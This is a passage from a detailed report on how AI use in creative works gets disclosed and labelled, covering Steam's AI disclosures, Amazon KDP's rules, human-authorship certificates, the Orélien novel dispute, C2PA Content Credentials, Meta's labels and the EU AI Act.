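In November 2026, 53% of the games released on Steam (2,790 of 5,253) carried an AI disclosure, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026), which uses data from SteamDB, an independent site that tracks Steam's public data. The share was 1.7% in January 2024, the month the rule began, according to a Reddit user's count of about 63,600 games, cited in 松本's *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (2026) on the Japanese site GameBusiness.jp.

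Several people have counted AI disclosures by year of release. Their counts include the SteamDB figures in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, a check of store pages for GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, and fragwyz's census of 53,597 games in *Three years of AI on Steam*. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* reports the yearly shares from the census and identifies fragwyz as Sulka Haro, who runs the game studio Mainframe Industries.

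| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | End of 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamDB, via GamesRadar+ | 12.0% | 22.1% | 41.7% | About 1 December |
| GaugeDB | 11.2% | 20.1% | 41.0% | Late in the year |
| Reddit user, via 松本 | 13.2% | 24.0% | 40.1% | About the end of October |
| fragwyz | 10.9% | 19.9% | 30.8% | July |

The counts agree well. The census has a lower figure for 2026 mainly because it stops in July, before the busiest months. GaugeDB can't read the pages of adult-only games, which may explain why it finds slightly fewer disclosures than SteamDB.

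All four counts rely on developers' disclosures, so they miss games whose developers used AI without disclosing it. They also count a game with one generated texture the same as one that is almost entirely generated. Some developers add the disclosure long after release, so the figures for older games can still rise.

We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a page run by Totally Human Media, sorts the statements by what developers used AI for. Among games with disclosures released since the rule began, 66% mention two-dimensional images, 29% marketing images, 17% translation, 14% writing, 14% code, and 5% brainstorming or prototyping. The 2026 wording seems to exempt these last two uses. Some of these mentions are left over from the older form. But the share mentioning code is higher, at 17%, among games with disclosures that aren't out yet, and many of their developers presumably filled in the new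 form. Some developers apparently prefer to disclose more than they have to, or haven't noticed that they no longer need to mention code.

Games that use AI only in their advertising are at the other extreme and make up 8% of the games that disclose AI use, by the Reddit user's count. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* quotes a developer who generated the logo images for the store page because "I am not an artist", and who promised that no AI art would appear in the game. Steam puts the same heading on that game's page as on the page of a game whose characters all came from an image generator.

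### Whether the label will stop meaning anything

Tim Sweeney, the best-known critic of these labels, has a commercial interest in the argument because he runs Epic Games, which owns a rival shop, the Epic Games Store. In November 2025 he argued that game shops have no good reason to tag games for AI, since developers will soon use it in almost everything they make. In June 2026 he called Valve's requirement irresponsible. *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"* (Koselke, 2026) quotes him comparing the label to a "Scarlet Letter" that makes success "much, much, much harder".

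These two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a label can hurt a game's sales only while some of its competitors don't have one. Sweeney could answer that the label is unfair now and will become useless once every game has it.

The November figure seems to support his prediction, since a label on 53% of new games doesn't narrow the choice much. But most of those games have hardly any players. Among 2026 releases, the Reddit user found disclosures on 47% of games with fewer than ten reviews but only 14% of games with at least a thousand. So the label still distinguishes a minority of the games that most people consider. Valve's rewrite also weakened Sweeney's argument, because AI can be involved in making nearly every game without every game containing AI art or writing.

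Supporters of the labels mostly argue that buyers have a right to know. The Dispute Index quotes the developer Mike Bithell calling the case for less-informed customers "a wild stance", and reports that the composer Joris de Man also thinks players should be told. *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz in which 88.4% of game workers supported disclosure. Nearly half disagreed with limiting it to content that players consume, and some complained that the statements were too vague.

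Vagueness is a better objection to Valve's system than the one Sweeney raises. If nearly every game eventually uses AI somewhere, a yes-or-no label will be useless, but a player who dislikes synthetic voices and doesn't mind machine translation will still want to know which of the two a game uses. According to 松本, Steam's standard filters can't exclude games that disclose AI, let alone games that use it for voices, though players have asked for such a filter. A programmer has released a browser extension that makes the AI disclosures easier to find.

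The Epic Games Store showed no disclosure comparable to Steam's in November 2025, according to The Dispute Index. In November 2024, the independent games site itch.io began requiring people who sell game assets there, such as packs of art and sounds, to say whether they had used generative AI. These sellers are the people most likely to know, and a developer who buys a texture from them can pass the information on. Even Sweeney accepts AI tags in marketplaces for digital assets, because he thinks buyers there need to know what rights they are getting.

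### Leaving the box unticked

Token edits do little to help a developer avoid the label under Valve's rule. Retouching a generated texture leaves AI material in the game, and adding a hundred hand-painted textures doesn't remove it. The rule is much stronger in this way than a value-share formula, but developers can easily avoid the label by not disclosing their use of AI.

Valve's reviewers can compare a developer's answers with the finished game and the store page, but they don't see the artist's files or the chat logs. They might recognise an unedited AI picture, but they would have little chance of spotting a competent repaint or a tidy machine translation. They are also overworked. Reviews were taking up to 12 business days in early November, and at the end of the month Valve cancelled its February 2027 game demo festival, citing "significant delays" in reviews. In January, 80 Level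 described the disclosure requirement as "lacklusterly enforced", and reviewers have had far more games to check since then.

For the census, fragwyz used archived store pages to find when each AI notice first appeared. Of the AI games that earned significant revenue, 22% added the notice after release, and *Crime Scene Cleaner* added it 20 months after. The additions cluster around January 2026, when Valve rewrote the form, which suggests that many developers were correcting an old omission, though some may have added AI content in a later update. Anyone who bought one of these games before its notice appeared did so without seeing it. The 22% includes only studios that eventually disclosed.

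A developer who ticks the box can still say very little. fragwyz compared the statements of 138 successful AI games (at least 1,000 reviews) with those of 400 unsuccessful ones (fewer than 50). Of the unsuccessful games' statements, 35% were a single line of ten words or fewer. The successful games' statements were longer, but 59% of them used minimising words such as "assist" or "supplementary", compared with 41% of the others. They were also more likely to mention that a person had reviewed or refined the result (21% against 12%).

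Such reassurance may be true, and many buyers of a mixed work want to know it. Chen quotes a common formula, which states that AI tools helped to create "some of this game's content" and that someone then reviewed it. But a studio could use that sentence whether it generated one poster or every character, and "reviewed" could mean a week of repainting or a glance before release.

Developers who disclose AI use also seem to do worse. Among games with at least 50 reviews, those that disclosed AI averaged 77% positive reviews and those that didn't averaged 83%. fragwyz found that AI games reached 100 reviews only about 55% as often as other games released in the same month. Neither comparison shows that the label caused the gap, because people who generate their art may also make worse games or spend less on advertising them. Experiments can separate the two explanations (see "What people take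 an AI label to mean").

Compliance depends on what developers believe, though, and many have watched players turn on *Tomb Raider* over two sentences. The *Content Survey* sets no specific penalty for failing to mention a pre-generated texture. A studio that says nothing risks embarrassment if players find one, as 11 bit studios did, while a studio that discloses can expect some players to refuse the game at once. Studios that are better at hiding their use of AI therefore gain more by staying silent. This may partly explain why so few popular games carry the label, although successful studios can also afford to hire artists.

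## Book rules under which later editing does not remove the label

Amazon's disclosure rule depends on who wrote the first version, so a novelist who publishes through Amazon must disclose a generated chapter however thoroughly they rewrite it. On Steam, by contrast, a studio can avoid disclosure by replacing a generated texture before release.

The *Content Guidelines* of Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service for e-books and printed books, require authors to tell Amazon about "AI-generated" text, images and translations when they publish a book or republish an edited one. Content that an AI tool created counts as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards." If the author created the content and used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it, it is "AI-assisted" and the author doesn't have to disclose it. The same applies if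 the author took ideas from a chatbot but wrote the text.

The rule dates from September 2023, when Cader (2023) quoted the same phrase about substantial edits in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*.

Only Amazon sees the declaration. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tried to persuade the company to publish it, but Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Guild, told the publishing commentator Jane Friedman that Amazon "still refuses to make the info public." But a shop could use Amazon's test to decide which books carry a public label, so the test is worth judging as a threshold for labelling.

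### Two chapters with opposite histories

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a chapter about a ferry sinking, then spends three weeks rewriting it until few of the original sentences are left. Another novelist writes a chapter about the same event and has a chatbot rewrite every sentence. Even if the finished chapters were nearly identical, under these rules the first would be AI-generated and have to be declared, while the second would be AI-assisted and would not.

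The result is the same for the flood articles. The editor's rewritten draft counts as AI-generated, and the reporter's restyled article counts as AI-assisted. The EU's customs rule about the "last" substantial processing would suggest the opposite labels.

Amazon classifies a book by who first put the material into words, which is close to asking whether the content came from AI but not identical. If a chatbot invents a murderer, a motive and a plot, and a person writes the novel, Amazon calls the book AI-assisted, even though much of the content came from the AI.

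Translations are an exception. If a chatbot translates a person's novel into English, KDP counts the translation as AI-generated, even after a human translator corrects it. But if the novel was already in English and the chatbot rewrote every sentence, it has only "refined" the book. The distinction makes some sense if a translation is a separate work with its own author, and KDP does require books to credit their translators. Still, it is odd that the author would have to declare only the translation when the chatbot could have chosen every word in both books.

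The dispute over *Shy Girl* also depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the text first. Mia Ballard says she wrote the novel and an editor later changed it with AI, which would make it AI-assisted under Amazon's definition. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* describes the publisher's conclusion in two ways, first that large portions of the book were "AI-generated" and then that they had been "passed through an AI". Amazon would treat those as different findings. Hachette asks authors a broader question, whether they are using AI during the writing process, according to countercraft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*.

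### What the first-version test gets right and wrong

The test's main advantage is its simplicity. Authors usually know whether they or a chatbot wrote the first version of a chapter, and nobody has to count words, price a draft or judge whether an edit was creative. Authors also can't remove the label with token edits, such as correcting commas, or by adding new scenes around the generated ones.

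But the test does not depend on how much a person rewrote. The novelist who spent three weeks on the ferry chapter is in the same category as someone who pasted in a chatbot's chapter unread, though the Copyright Office would let that novelist claim copyright in the rewritten sentences. If the label is meant to protect human trades, this is a serious flaw, because an author who starts with a chatbot's draft gains nothing by putting more work into it.

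Both of Amazon's definitions could apply when an author replaces every sentence of a chatbot's chapter. The author has arguably made very substantial edits, which leaves the chapter AI-generated. But the author could also say that the chatbot's chapter was brainstorming, and that they "ultimately created the text" themselves. Amazon's guidelines don't settle which description is right, so some authors will choose the one that suits them.

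The test also gives writers a reason to write a short first draft themselves. Suppose a novelist writes a 300-word sketch and a chatbot turns it into a 3,000-word chapter. At least 90% of the words are the chatbot's, but the novelist can say that AI "improved" something a person created. A stricter reader would say that the chatbot created the other 2,700 words. Amazon sets no limit on how much a text can grow and still count as AI-assisted. Even a full-length draft doesn't have to be good, so someone could type one carelessly and have the chatbot do the real writing.

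Many books have no clear first version. A writer might draft a scene, have a chatbot extend it, cut half of the addition and ask for a new ending, so each passage has its own history. This is the same part-or-whole problem as in the flashlight case. A chatbot that restyles the reporter's or novelist's work is an editor if the unit is the chapter, but it has created many new sentences if the unit is the sentence.

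The hardest problem is proving who wrote the first draft, because the finished chapter doesn't show it. Amazon says it enforces its guidelines with software and human reviewers, and it may ask for more information before selling a book. It can reject or remove a book that breaks the guidelines, and the author can appeal.

Some authors don't want to disclose anything. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, and she advises others not to disclose their use of it. Amazon doesn't show readers what authors declare, so an author could make an honest declaration to the company and still not tell readers. A private declaration probably loses an author few sales. If Amazon put it on the book's page, authors would have much more reason to lie, and the company would be no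 better at catching them.

### Certificates for human-written books

Amazon keeps authors' AI declarations private, but authors who didn't use AI can advertise the fact. The Authors Guild launched its "Human Authored" certificate for members in January 2025 and opened it to anyone with a book published in the United States in March 2026. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly (2026).

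The Authors Guild's certificate is stricter about editing than Amazon's rule. The Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows AI to generate or modify only a de minimis amount of the text. It permits an AI-generated index and spelling and grammar tools that suggest changes to individual words, but an author who has AI rewrite full sentences can't certify the book. The novelist whose chapter a chatbot restyled wouldn't have to declare anything to Amazon but couldn't use the Guild's mark.

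The Authors Guild's terms originally allowed AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining". The Guild's *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms* explain that some authors complained, and the Guild accepted that a detailed AI outline could replace a good deal of human creativity. It then removed "brainstorming" and "outlining" from the definition. In its FAQ, the Guild now accepts such help only "at a very high level", and says that using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the "spirit" of the certificate even if no AI text appears in the book.

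The crime writer's book with a chatbot's plot seems to qualify under the formal definition, which still covers only text, while breaking the spirit of the scheme. The Guild says this definition mirrors the Copyright Office's approach. The Society of Authors, which runs a sister scheme in Britain under the same name, explicitly allowed brainstorming when its scheme launched, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*.

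For each title, every author must sign a licence agreement warranting that the work is Human Authored. Non-members pay $10 a title and prove their identity through an outside service. Nobody can certify more than ten titles a year without permission. The Guild then issues a registration number that readers can look up. It doesn't check the manuscript, because it knows of no truly reliable way to do so (see "Whether the AI share of an edited work can be measured").

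Someone who certifies a book that contains AI-generated text has broken the licence and infringed a trademark, and may have defrauded consumers. The Guild promises enforcement and warns of significant damages. Rasenberger says it can send legal letters, ask retailers to take books down and, if necessary, sue. But she also says any lawsuit costs at least six figures, and the Guild would have to prove that AI wrote the text.

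Friedman argues that a certificate without independent verification "is not meaningful." Rasenberger replies that most authors are honest and that publishing already relies on signed promises. Publishers don't independently verify that a manuscript is original before signing a contract. Rasenberger's reply is fair where deliberate fraud is concerned, since a person selling hundreds of generated novels has little reason to pay for a certificate and show identification.

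It is less convincing about ordinary authors who misjudge what they did. After talking to small presses that use a detector, Friedman guessed that between a quarter and half of works, especially nonfiction, now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. One reader of her article asked how an author could be sure about a manuscript years in the making, when an early editor might have used AI without saying so. Under the Guild's rule, sentences that editor rewrote with AI could make the book ineligible.

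Books By People, a British company, looks at more evidence. When it launched in 2025, it certified whole publishers after reviewing sample titles and editorial practices. Its co-founder Esme Dennys told Publishers Weekly (2025) that it had rejected automated detectors as too easy to fool and too error-prone. The company now also reviews each title, using the manuscript's history, "signature analysis" and accounts of how the author created it. The publisher joins as a member and registers the books, whereas the Guild's scheme relies on a licence signed by the author. The company's website sets out no penalty for a false claim, although Geek Native reported plans for annual spot checks.

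The definition quoted in Rare Book Monthly requires the "structure, voice and character development" to come from the author. It allows AI to help with spelling or formatting, but not to generate or rewrite "meaningful content". A novel whose plot came from a chatbot would seem to be disqualified, even if a person wrote the sentences.

| How the novel came about | Must the author tell Amazon? | Human Authored? | Books By People? |
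|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it and software corrected the spelling | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a chatbot rewrote every sentence | No | No | No |
| A chatbot wrote it and a person rewrote half | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot wrote it and a person replaced every sentence | Probably | By the definition, but not in spirit | Probably not |
| A chatbot invented the plot and characters and a person wrote the text | No | By the definition, but not in spirit | Probably not |

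Both certificates are closer to the FTC's "all or virtually all" standard than to a first-version test. False negatives are also less of a problem for them than for Amazon, because an author who is unsure can leave the mark off.

### The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's novel

In September 2026 an anonymous account on X accused the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien of using AI to write almost all of his novel *C'était ça ou mourir*. An analysis by the detection company Pangram supported the accusation. Its designer had no doubt that the text contained AI writing but acknowledged that the result was statistical and left some uncertainty, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). Orélien, who was also accused of plagiarism, denied the AI accusation.

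On 25 September the academy that awards the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, removed the novel from its list of sixteen. The academy said the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI.

Boréal, his Canadian publisher, took longer to decide. Fragasso-Marquis (2026) reported in *Utilisation de l'IA* that in mid-October Boréal acknowledged it had no proof he had used AI, though it condemned the plagiarism he had by then admitted. Boréal had been helping him collect evidence of how he wrote the book, but three days later Glorieux (2026) reported in *Allégations d'IA* that he had given up trying to document its origins.

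Ndongo reports in *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien* that when Boréal dropped Orélien on 21 October, it said AI had played a part in the writing process despite his assurances. The new evidence was AI traces in the metadata of his working files, according to Legouge (2026) in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027, because of undisclosed AI use.

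The prize academy and the publishers each made a decision for their own purposes, and they didn't all decide the same question. The academy judged how much of the book AI had probably written. Boréal needed to show only that Orélien had used AI after assuring it that he hadn't, much as the Indie Game Awards had done with *Clair Obscur*. His admitted plagiarism probably counted against him with both.

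None of them established who wrote the first version. The metadata traces could come from a chatbot that drafted the chapters or from one that polished chapters Orélien had written. Amazon would require a declaration only in the first case. The day after Boréal dropped him, Orélien still insisted that he had written the book, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026). Under Amazon's definition, his claim could be true even if a chatbot had reworded every page.

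## C2PA, which records edits instead of setting a threshold

A full provenance record of Thélyson Orélien's novel could have shown whether a chatbot drafted or polished it, because such a record lists the steps in order. The leading technical standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped found.

The C2PA standard covers how software should record what happened to a file. It leaves others to decide what to call a product, whereas customs law, the FTC, Steam and Amazon all have rules for deciding that.

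### How a Content Credential works

C2PA calls these records Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, describes how a program builds one from statements called assertions. One assertion might identify the camera, and another might list actions such as cropping. Another must contain a hash of the picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file.

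The program puts references to all the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which the program usually stores inside the file. Anyone with the right software can recalculate the hash and check the signature. The check fails if someone has altered the picture or the manifest since the program signed the claim.

When a person edits the file in another program, that program adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. The new manifest identifies the earlier version as its parent, so software can follow the links back to the first version. In an example from C2PA's implementation guidance, a photojournalist takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, and a newspaper's media editor crops it and adds a vignette. The edited file gets a manifest that lists both changes and points to the original photograph.

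Judge Barnett had a parts list and a video of the assembly when he decided the flashlight case. A Content Credential provides a similar record for an edited picture, but its signature belongs to a device or program rather than to the person who made the edits. Version 2.0 of C2PA, released in January 2024, removed the fields that identified people, so a record can show that a person retouched a picture without showing who.

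### One picture, three steps

Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a market square, a designer repaints the shop signs by hand, and an AI tool then removes a tree. C2PA's paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) has an example of each kind of step. The program used for each step records what it did as an action and adds a "digitalSourceType", a standard term for where the material came from.

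| Step | Actions in the new manifest | digitalSourceType |
|---|---|---|
| An image generator makes the picture | `c2pa.created` | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` |
| The designer repaints the signs | `c2pa.opened`, then `c2pa.edited` | `humanEdits` |
| An AI tool removes the tree | `c2pa.opened`, then `c2pa.edited` | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` |

`trainedAlgorithmicMedia` means an AI model created the whole picture. `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` means someone used generative AI to add to, correct or enhance existing material. Every standard manifest must include either a "created" or an "opened" action, which shows whether the program started a new file or opened an existing one.

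Even if the designer spent a month on the shop signs, the generator's manifest would still be in the file. Later programs can redact some assertions, for instance to keep private details out of a public version, but the specification forbids them from redacting the list of actions, so human editing can't remove the AI step from an intact record. Amazon's rule about generated text is just as strict, but it relies on the author to disclose that a chatbot wrote the first version.

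This protection has a gap, because the specification lets a program redact the link between an edited file and its earlier version. If nothing else refers to the earlier manifest, the program must then remove that manifest too, along with any AI step in it. The program must record the removal, so a careful reader would see that something was missing but might not know that an image generator had been used. C2PA discourages replacing the entire record but doesn't prohibit it, and suggests that a publisher might want to leave only its own publishing information.

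A complete record would distinguish the two flood articles, because it would show that one began with a chatbot and the other with a person.

But the record begins only when someone uses a program that supports the standard. If an editor copies a chatbot's draft into a word processor, it may record only that a person created the document. Max Spero of Pangram made the same objection to software that logs keystrokes.

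### Regions, prompts and human oversight

The list of actions doesn't show how large an edit was. Repainting one letter of a shop sign and repainting the whole square could both appear as `c2pa.edited` with `humanEdits`.

For AI edits to part of a work, C2PA also recommends recording a "region of interest". In the tree example, the region is a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels. In a video, the region can combine an area with a time range, for example to show that AI replaced a speaker's face between 32.5 and 47 seconds. In a PDF, it can be particular paragraphs. If a chatbot wrote the fifty words that contain a column's central argument, the record could identify those words.

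Regions are probably the most useful part of the standard for labelling mixed works, because they let readers see what changed. They are less useful for measuring how much an edit matters. The rectangle around the tree would cover about 1.3% of a 12-megapixel photograph, but the figure could be just as small if the AI had removed a person holding a weapon.

Programs can also record the prompts, reference images and settings someone gave the AI. Such a record could have helped in the copyright disputes. Kashtanova's drawing for *Rose Enigma* would appear as a reference image, and a judge could read the prompts for Jason Allen's prize-winning picture. Invoke launched its own tool for keeping these records when it registered the cheese picture. But including prompts is optional, so Allen, who refused to disclose his, could have left them out. Because prompts may contain personal information,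 C2PA also advises developers to get the writer's consent before including them.

These inputs are things someone fed into a computer process. If an artist looks at an AI picture and paints something similar from scratch, there is no input to record. Steam's current rule probably exempts the same artist.

Another optional field describes the level of human oversight, and the July paper gives `prompt_guided` as an example. The field describes how someone supervised the AI, so it wouldn't show that a designer spent a month repainting the result, even though many readers would want a measure of that human contribution. It is also rather coarse because `prompt_guided` could presumably describe both Allen's 624 prompts and a single line typed by someone else.

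### Two source types for the same kind of edit

C2PA's terms are not entirely consistent. In the July paper's general example of AI modification, a program opens an existing file, enhances it with AI and records `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. But in the tree example, a program opens an existing image, edits it with AI and records `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`.

The paper itself defines `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` as the term for works that AI created entirely, without directly using existing media, so it seems wrong for an enhanced photograph. One could argue that the term describes only the pixels the AI produced in that step, but then the pixels that replaced the tree should have the same term.

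The paper is only guidance, and the specification takes precedence, but developers are likely to copy the paper's examples. Two honest developers could write programs that remove the same tree from the same photograph but record the edit differently. Any platform that bases its labels on these terms might then treat the two files differently.

### Who decides what gets a label

A platform that receives a Content Credential still has to decide whether to show a label, and that decision depends on which part of the recorded history the platform considers.

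| Show a label if | Generated picture, retouched by hand | Photograph, tree removed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any step used AI | Label | Label |
| The earliest step used AI | Label | No label |
| The latest step used AI | No label | Label |

These are roughly the "Any AI?" question, Amazon's rule for text and the EU's customs rule about the last substantial processing. C2PA's standard is compatible with all three. The rewritten flood article would get the same results as the generated picture, and the restyled article would get the same results as the photograph.

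With C2PA, whoever displays the record still has to set a threshold, a decision that would otherwise fall to the person who made the work. One advantage is that software can record an AI edit the maker didn't know about, since some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically. Another is that a platform can change its rule later without asking millions of people to declare their work again. But two platforms can label the same file differently, and the maker may not know which label to expect.

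The law may settle some of this. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report that Microsoft published in February, describe a California law whose duties for large platforms begin in January 2027. Platforms will have to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and, where technically feasible, keep it. They must also tell users when that data reliably indicates that AI "generated or substantially altered" the content. (The EU's marking duties fall on toolmakers, and "The EU AI Act's tests of changed meaning and editorial responsibility" covers them.)

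The word "substantially" requires a threshold, which C2PA doesn't set. C2PA's source types don't distinguish a substantial alteration from a slight one, so each platform will have to judge from the regions and descriptions of the edits, if the editing program recorded any.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In 2024, Meta applied the same "Made with AI" label for every AI signal it detected in an image. The photography site PetaPixel found in tests that Photoshop's generative fill tool triggered the label even when it changed only a "tiny speck", according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

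In July Meta conceded that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". It explained that retouching tools had added the same kind of signals, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta replaced "Made with AI" with "AI info", which people could click to learn more. The new label was less accusatory but also less informative, and a retouched photograph could still get the same label as a generated one.

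When Meta moved the notice for edited pictures into a menu in September, it promised labels that would "better reflect the extent of AI used", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024).

As of early 2026, Meta places its "AI info" label according to whether the metadata indicates that AI created or modified the content. The label appears on the post if AI created the content, and in the options menu if AI modified it. Users must label realistic video and audio themselves if anyone made or altered it digitally, but they don't have to label images. Meta may also automatically label anything made or edited with its own AI tools.

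This rule is much fairer to someone who removed a speck of dust. But "modified" also includes replacing a face in a news photograph, so that edit gets only a notice in the menu too. Meta reduced overlabelling of minor edits, but it also hid more of the labels on serious edits, where readers most need to see them.

The inconsistent source types in C2PA's examples could also affect Meta's labels. Meta's help page doesn't list which terms count as "created". If `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` does, a photograph enhanced with AI could get a label on the post or only a notice in the menu, depending on which example the program's developers followed.

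PetaPixel argued in July 2024 that rewording the label wouldn't stop the system from seeming to "punish" photographers who used Photoshop more harshly than people who generated whole images. A label based on metadata can appear only if the toolmaker adds the metadata and nobody removes it. A photographer who uses mainstream software and keeps its metadata is therefore easier to label than someone who uses a generator that adds none.

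### Records that disappear

A Content Credential is easy to remove and is sometimes lost by accident. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms and other older systems routinely remove or corrupt metadata. These systems also often resize or compress a picture, so it no longer matches its hash. A screenshot of the picture doesn't include the record either.

Young and colleagues show how five platforms labelled the same picture in February 2026. The picture came from Microsoft Designer, an image tool, which had attached a Content Credential to it. LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically. In the screenshots from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appears only after the uploader chose to add one.

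One picture can't show how often platforms lose these records, and the screenshots don't show whether the other four platforms deleted the credential or just didn't display it. But the picture was entirely AI-generated, so it should have been an easy case. If Facebook and Instagram wouldn't have labelled it without the uploader's help, Meta's system missed a picture that its rule for "created" content covers.

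C2PA deals with lost records by keeping a copy elsewhere. A publisher can store the manifest in an online repository and put an invisible watermark in the picture that points to it. Software can also find the manifest without a watermark by calculating a fingerprint, a code that stays roughly the same after small changes, and searching the repository for a match. (Statistical watermarks in text work differently and are covered in "Whether the AI share of an edited work can be measured".)

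In one of C2PA's scenarios, a news reader called Charlie finds a resized photograph with no credential on social media. Charlie's browser submits the picture to a lookup service, which finds the original and its record. Charlie then compares the two pictures by eye.

Young and colleagues are more cautious. They considered 60 combinations of results from checking a picture's manifest, watermark and fingerprint, and found that only 20 allowed high confidence. The combinations aren't equally likely, so this isn't a one-in-three success rate. All 20 require a file identical to the one the toolmaker signed, so Charlie's resized picture wouldn't qualify. If the watermark leads to a record but the file has changed, they recommend not showing the result to the general public, who might trust it too much.

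This is a particular problem for mixed works. If someone edits a signed picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the picture no longer matches its record. A lookup might find the earlier version, but it couldn't show who made the later changes or whether they used AI. If Young and colleagues' advice were followed, an ordinary reader might not even see the earlier version.

### Records that are incomplete or false

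An intact record may still omit a lot. Recording regions, prompts and human oversight is optional, and the assertion that contains the oversight field requires only the type of AI model. When someone adds a picture without its own manifest to a larger work, the program can label the picture as generated only if it has information that a generator made it. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification recommends that programs declare whether their list of actions is complete. This should help, because at present a record with no AI step could mean that nobody used AI or that the program didn't detect it.

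A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but it doesn't prove that the record was true to begin with. If the program or camera received false information, it signs a false history.

Young and colleagues see a serious weakness in signing on a person's own device, because someone who owns a computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifests. Phones are better protected. Expensive cameras may have secure chips, but Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional camera working offline can't provide high-confidence records. They want cameras to sign in a protected part of the hardware. They also describe how a forger with a stolen signing certificate could make a generated picture look like a photograph from a camera.

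A false record is worse than a missing label because it gives people a reason to trust the picture. A photographer who wants to win a contest or sell a picture to a newspaper has an obvious motive to create one.

C2PA maintains a list of trusted signers and can revoke their certificates. In 2025 it began certifying products that follow the standard. Certificates can now indicate how secure the signing device is, so platforms could treat a record from a protected server differently from one made on an ordinary laptop. But revocation works only after someone discovers and reports a problem, and platforms have no agreed way to explain security levels to the public. Young and colleagues fear that each platform will choose its own way.

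### A token edit that adds a label

Young and colleagues describe a token edit that would add a label to an authentic photograph, unlike those in earlier sections, which would help someone avoid a label. Someone makes a trivial change to the photograph with an AI tool, and the tool accurately records that AI modified it. If a platform then shows only "AI-modified", it casts doubt on the whole photograph, although everything important in it is real.

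A government might want people to dismiss a photograph of police violence, for example, or a company might want them to dismiss one of a chemical spill. Either could try this without forging anything, by making a small AI edit that gets the real photograph labelled. Young and colleagues present this as a scenario and didn't test it on the public, but PetaPixel did trigger Meta's original label by editing only a tiny speck.

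They suggest showing the original picture next to the edited one and marking the area that changed. A reader who saw that AI had altered only a patch of sky could then ignore the edit. This seems the right remedy, and C2PA's standard already supports it. But it works only if the editing tool records the region, the platform keeps that record, and the reader looks at it. Meta's current rule would be a simpler way to help, because it puts the notice in a menu, where it does little to discredit a photograph.

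Hiding the notice for small edits would be safer still if software could identify them. C2PA's specification uses the term "editorial transformation" for a change that alters the meaning or intent of a work. Young and colleagues report wide agreement that labels should distinguish such edits from minor touch-ups, but they acknowledge that this is hard in practice.

### History without judgment

C2PA's general reply to complaints about misleading records is one of its guiding principles, that its specifications should not make "value judgments" about whether provenance data is good or bad. Software should check that the data belongs to the file, is correctly formatted and has not been tampered with. Young and colleagues add that a valid record does not prove the content is true, and that people have to decide how far to trust the signer.

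A Content Credential can accurately record that a photo came from a camera even if the scene was staged, so it does not certify that what the photo shows is true.

C2PA's approach is only a partial answer to what happened at Meta. The metadata was correct, and Meta chose the misleading words. But C2PA helped choose the categories that platforms now use, and `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` covers both removing a speck and replacing a face. A platform that receives this term without a record of which region was edited can do little better than guess. C2PA could require programs that can record regions to do so, without judging whether any edit is good or bad.

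The reply doesn't help with lost, incomplete or false records, because in those cases the history that C2PA is supposed to provide is missing or wrong. Voluntary records also do little to stop people who want to hide their use of AI, since they can remove the record or use tools that never make one.

Young and colleagues also worry about authentic work that has no record. As Content Credentials become more common, people may start to distrust pictures without them. Someone who films an atrocity on an old phone would have no credentials to show, even though no AI was involved.

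## The EU AI Act's tests of changed meaning and editorial responsibility

C2PA leaves the threshold to whoever displays its records, but the EU's AI Act sets some legal thresholds. They depend on whether AI changed the meaning of a work, whether people could mistake the result for something real and, for text, whether a person checked it before publication, but hardly at all on how much of the work AI did.

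### Two duties and their dates

Article 50(2) of the Act requires companies that offer systems for generating or altering text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Article 50(4) requires anyone who uses such a system professionally to label deepfakes, as well as AI text published to inform the public "on matters of public interest". A publisher can't rely on the system maker's mark instead of a label, because readers would need software to see the mark.

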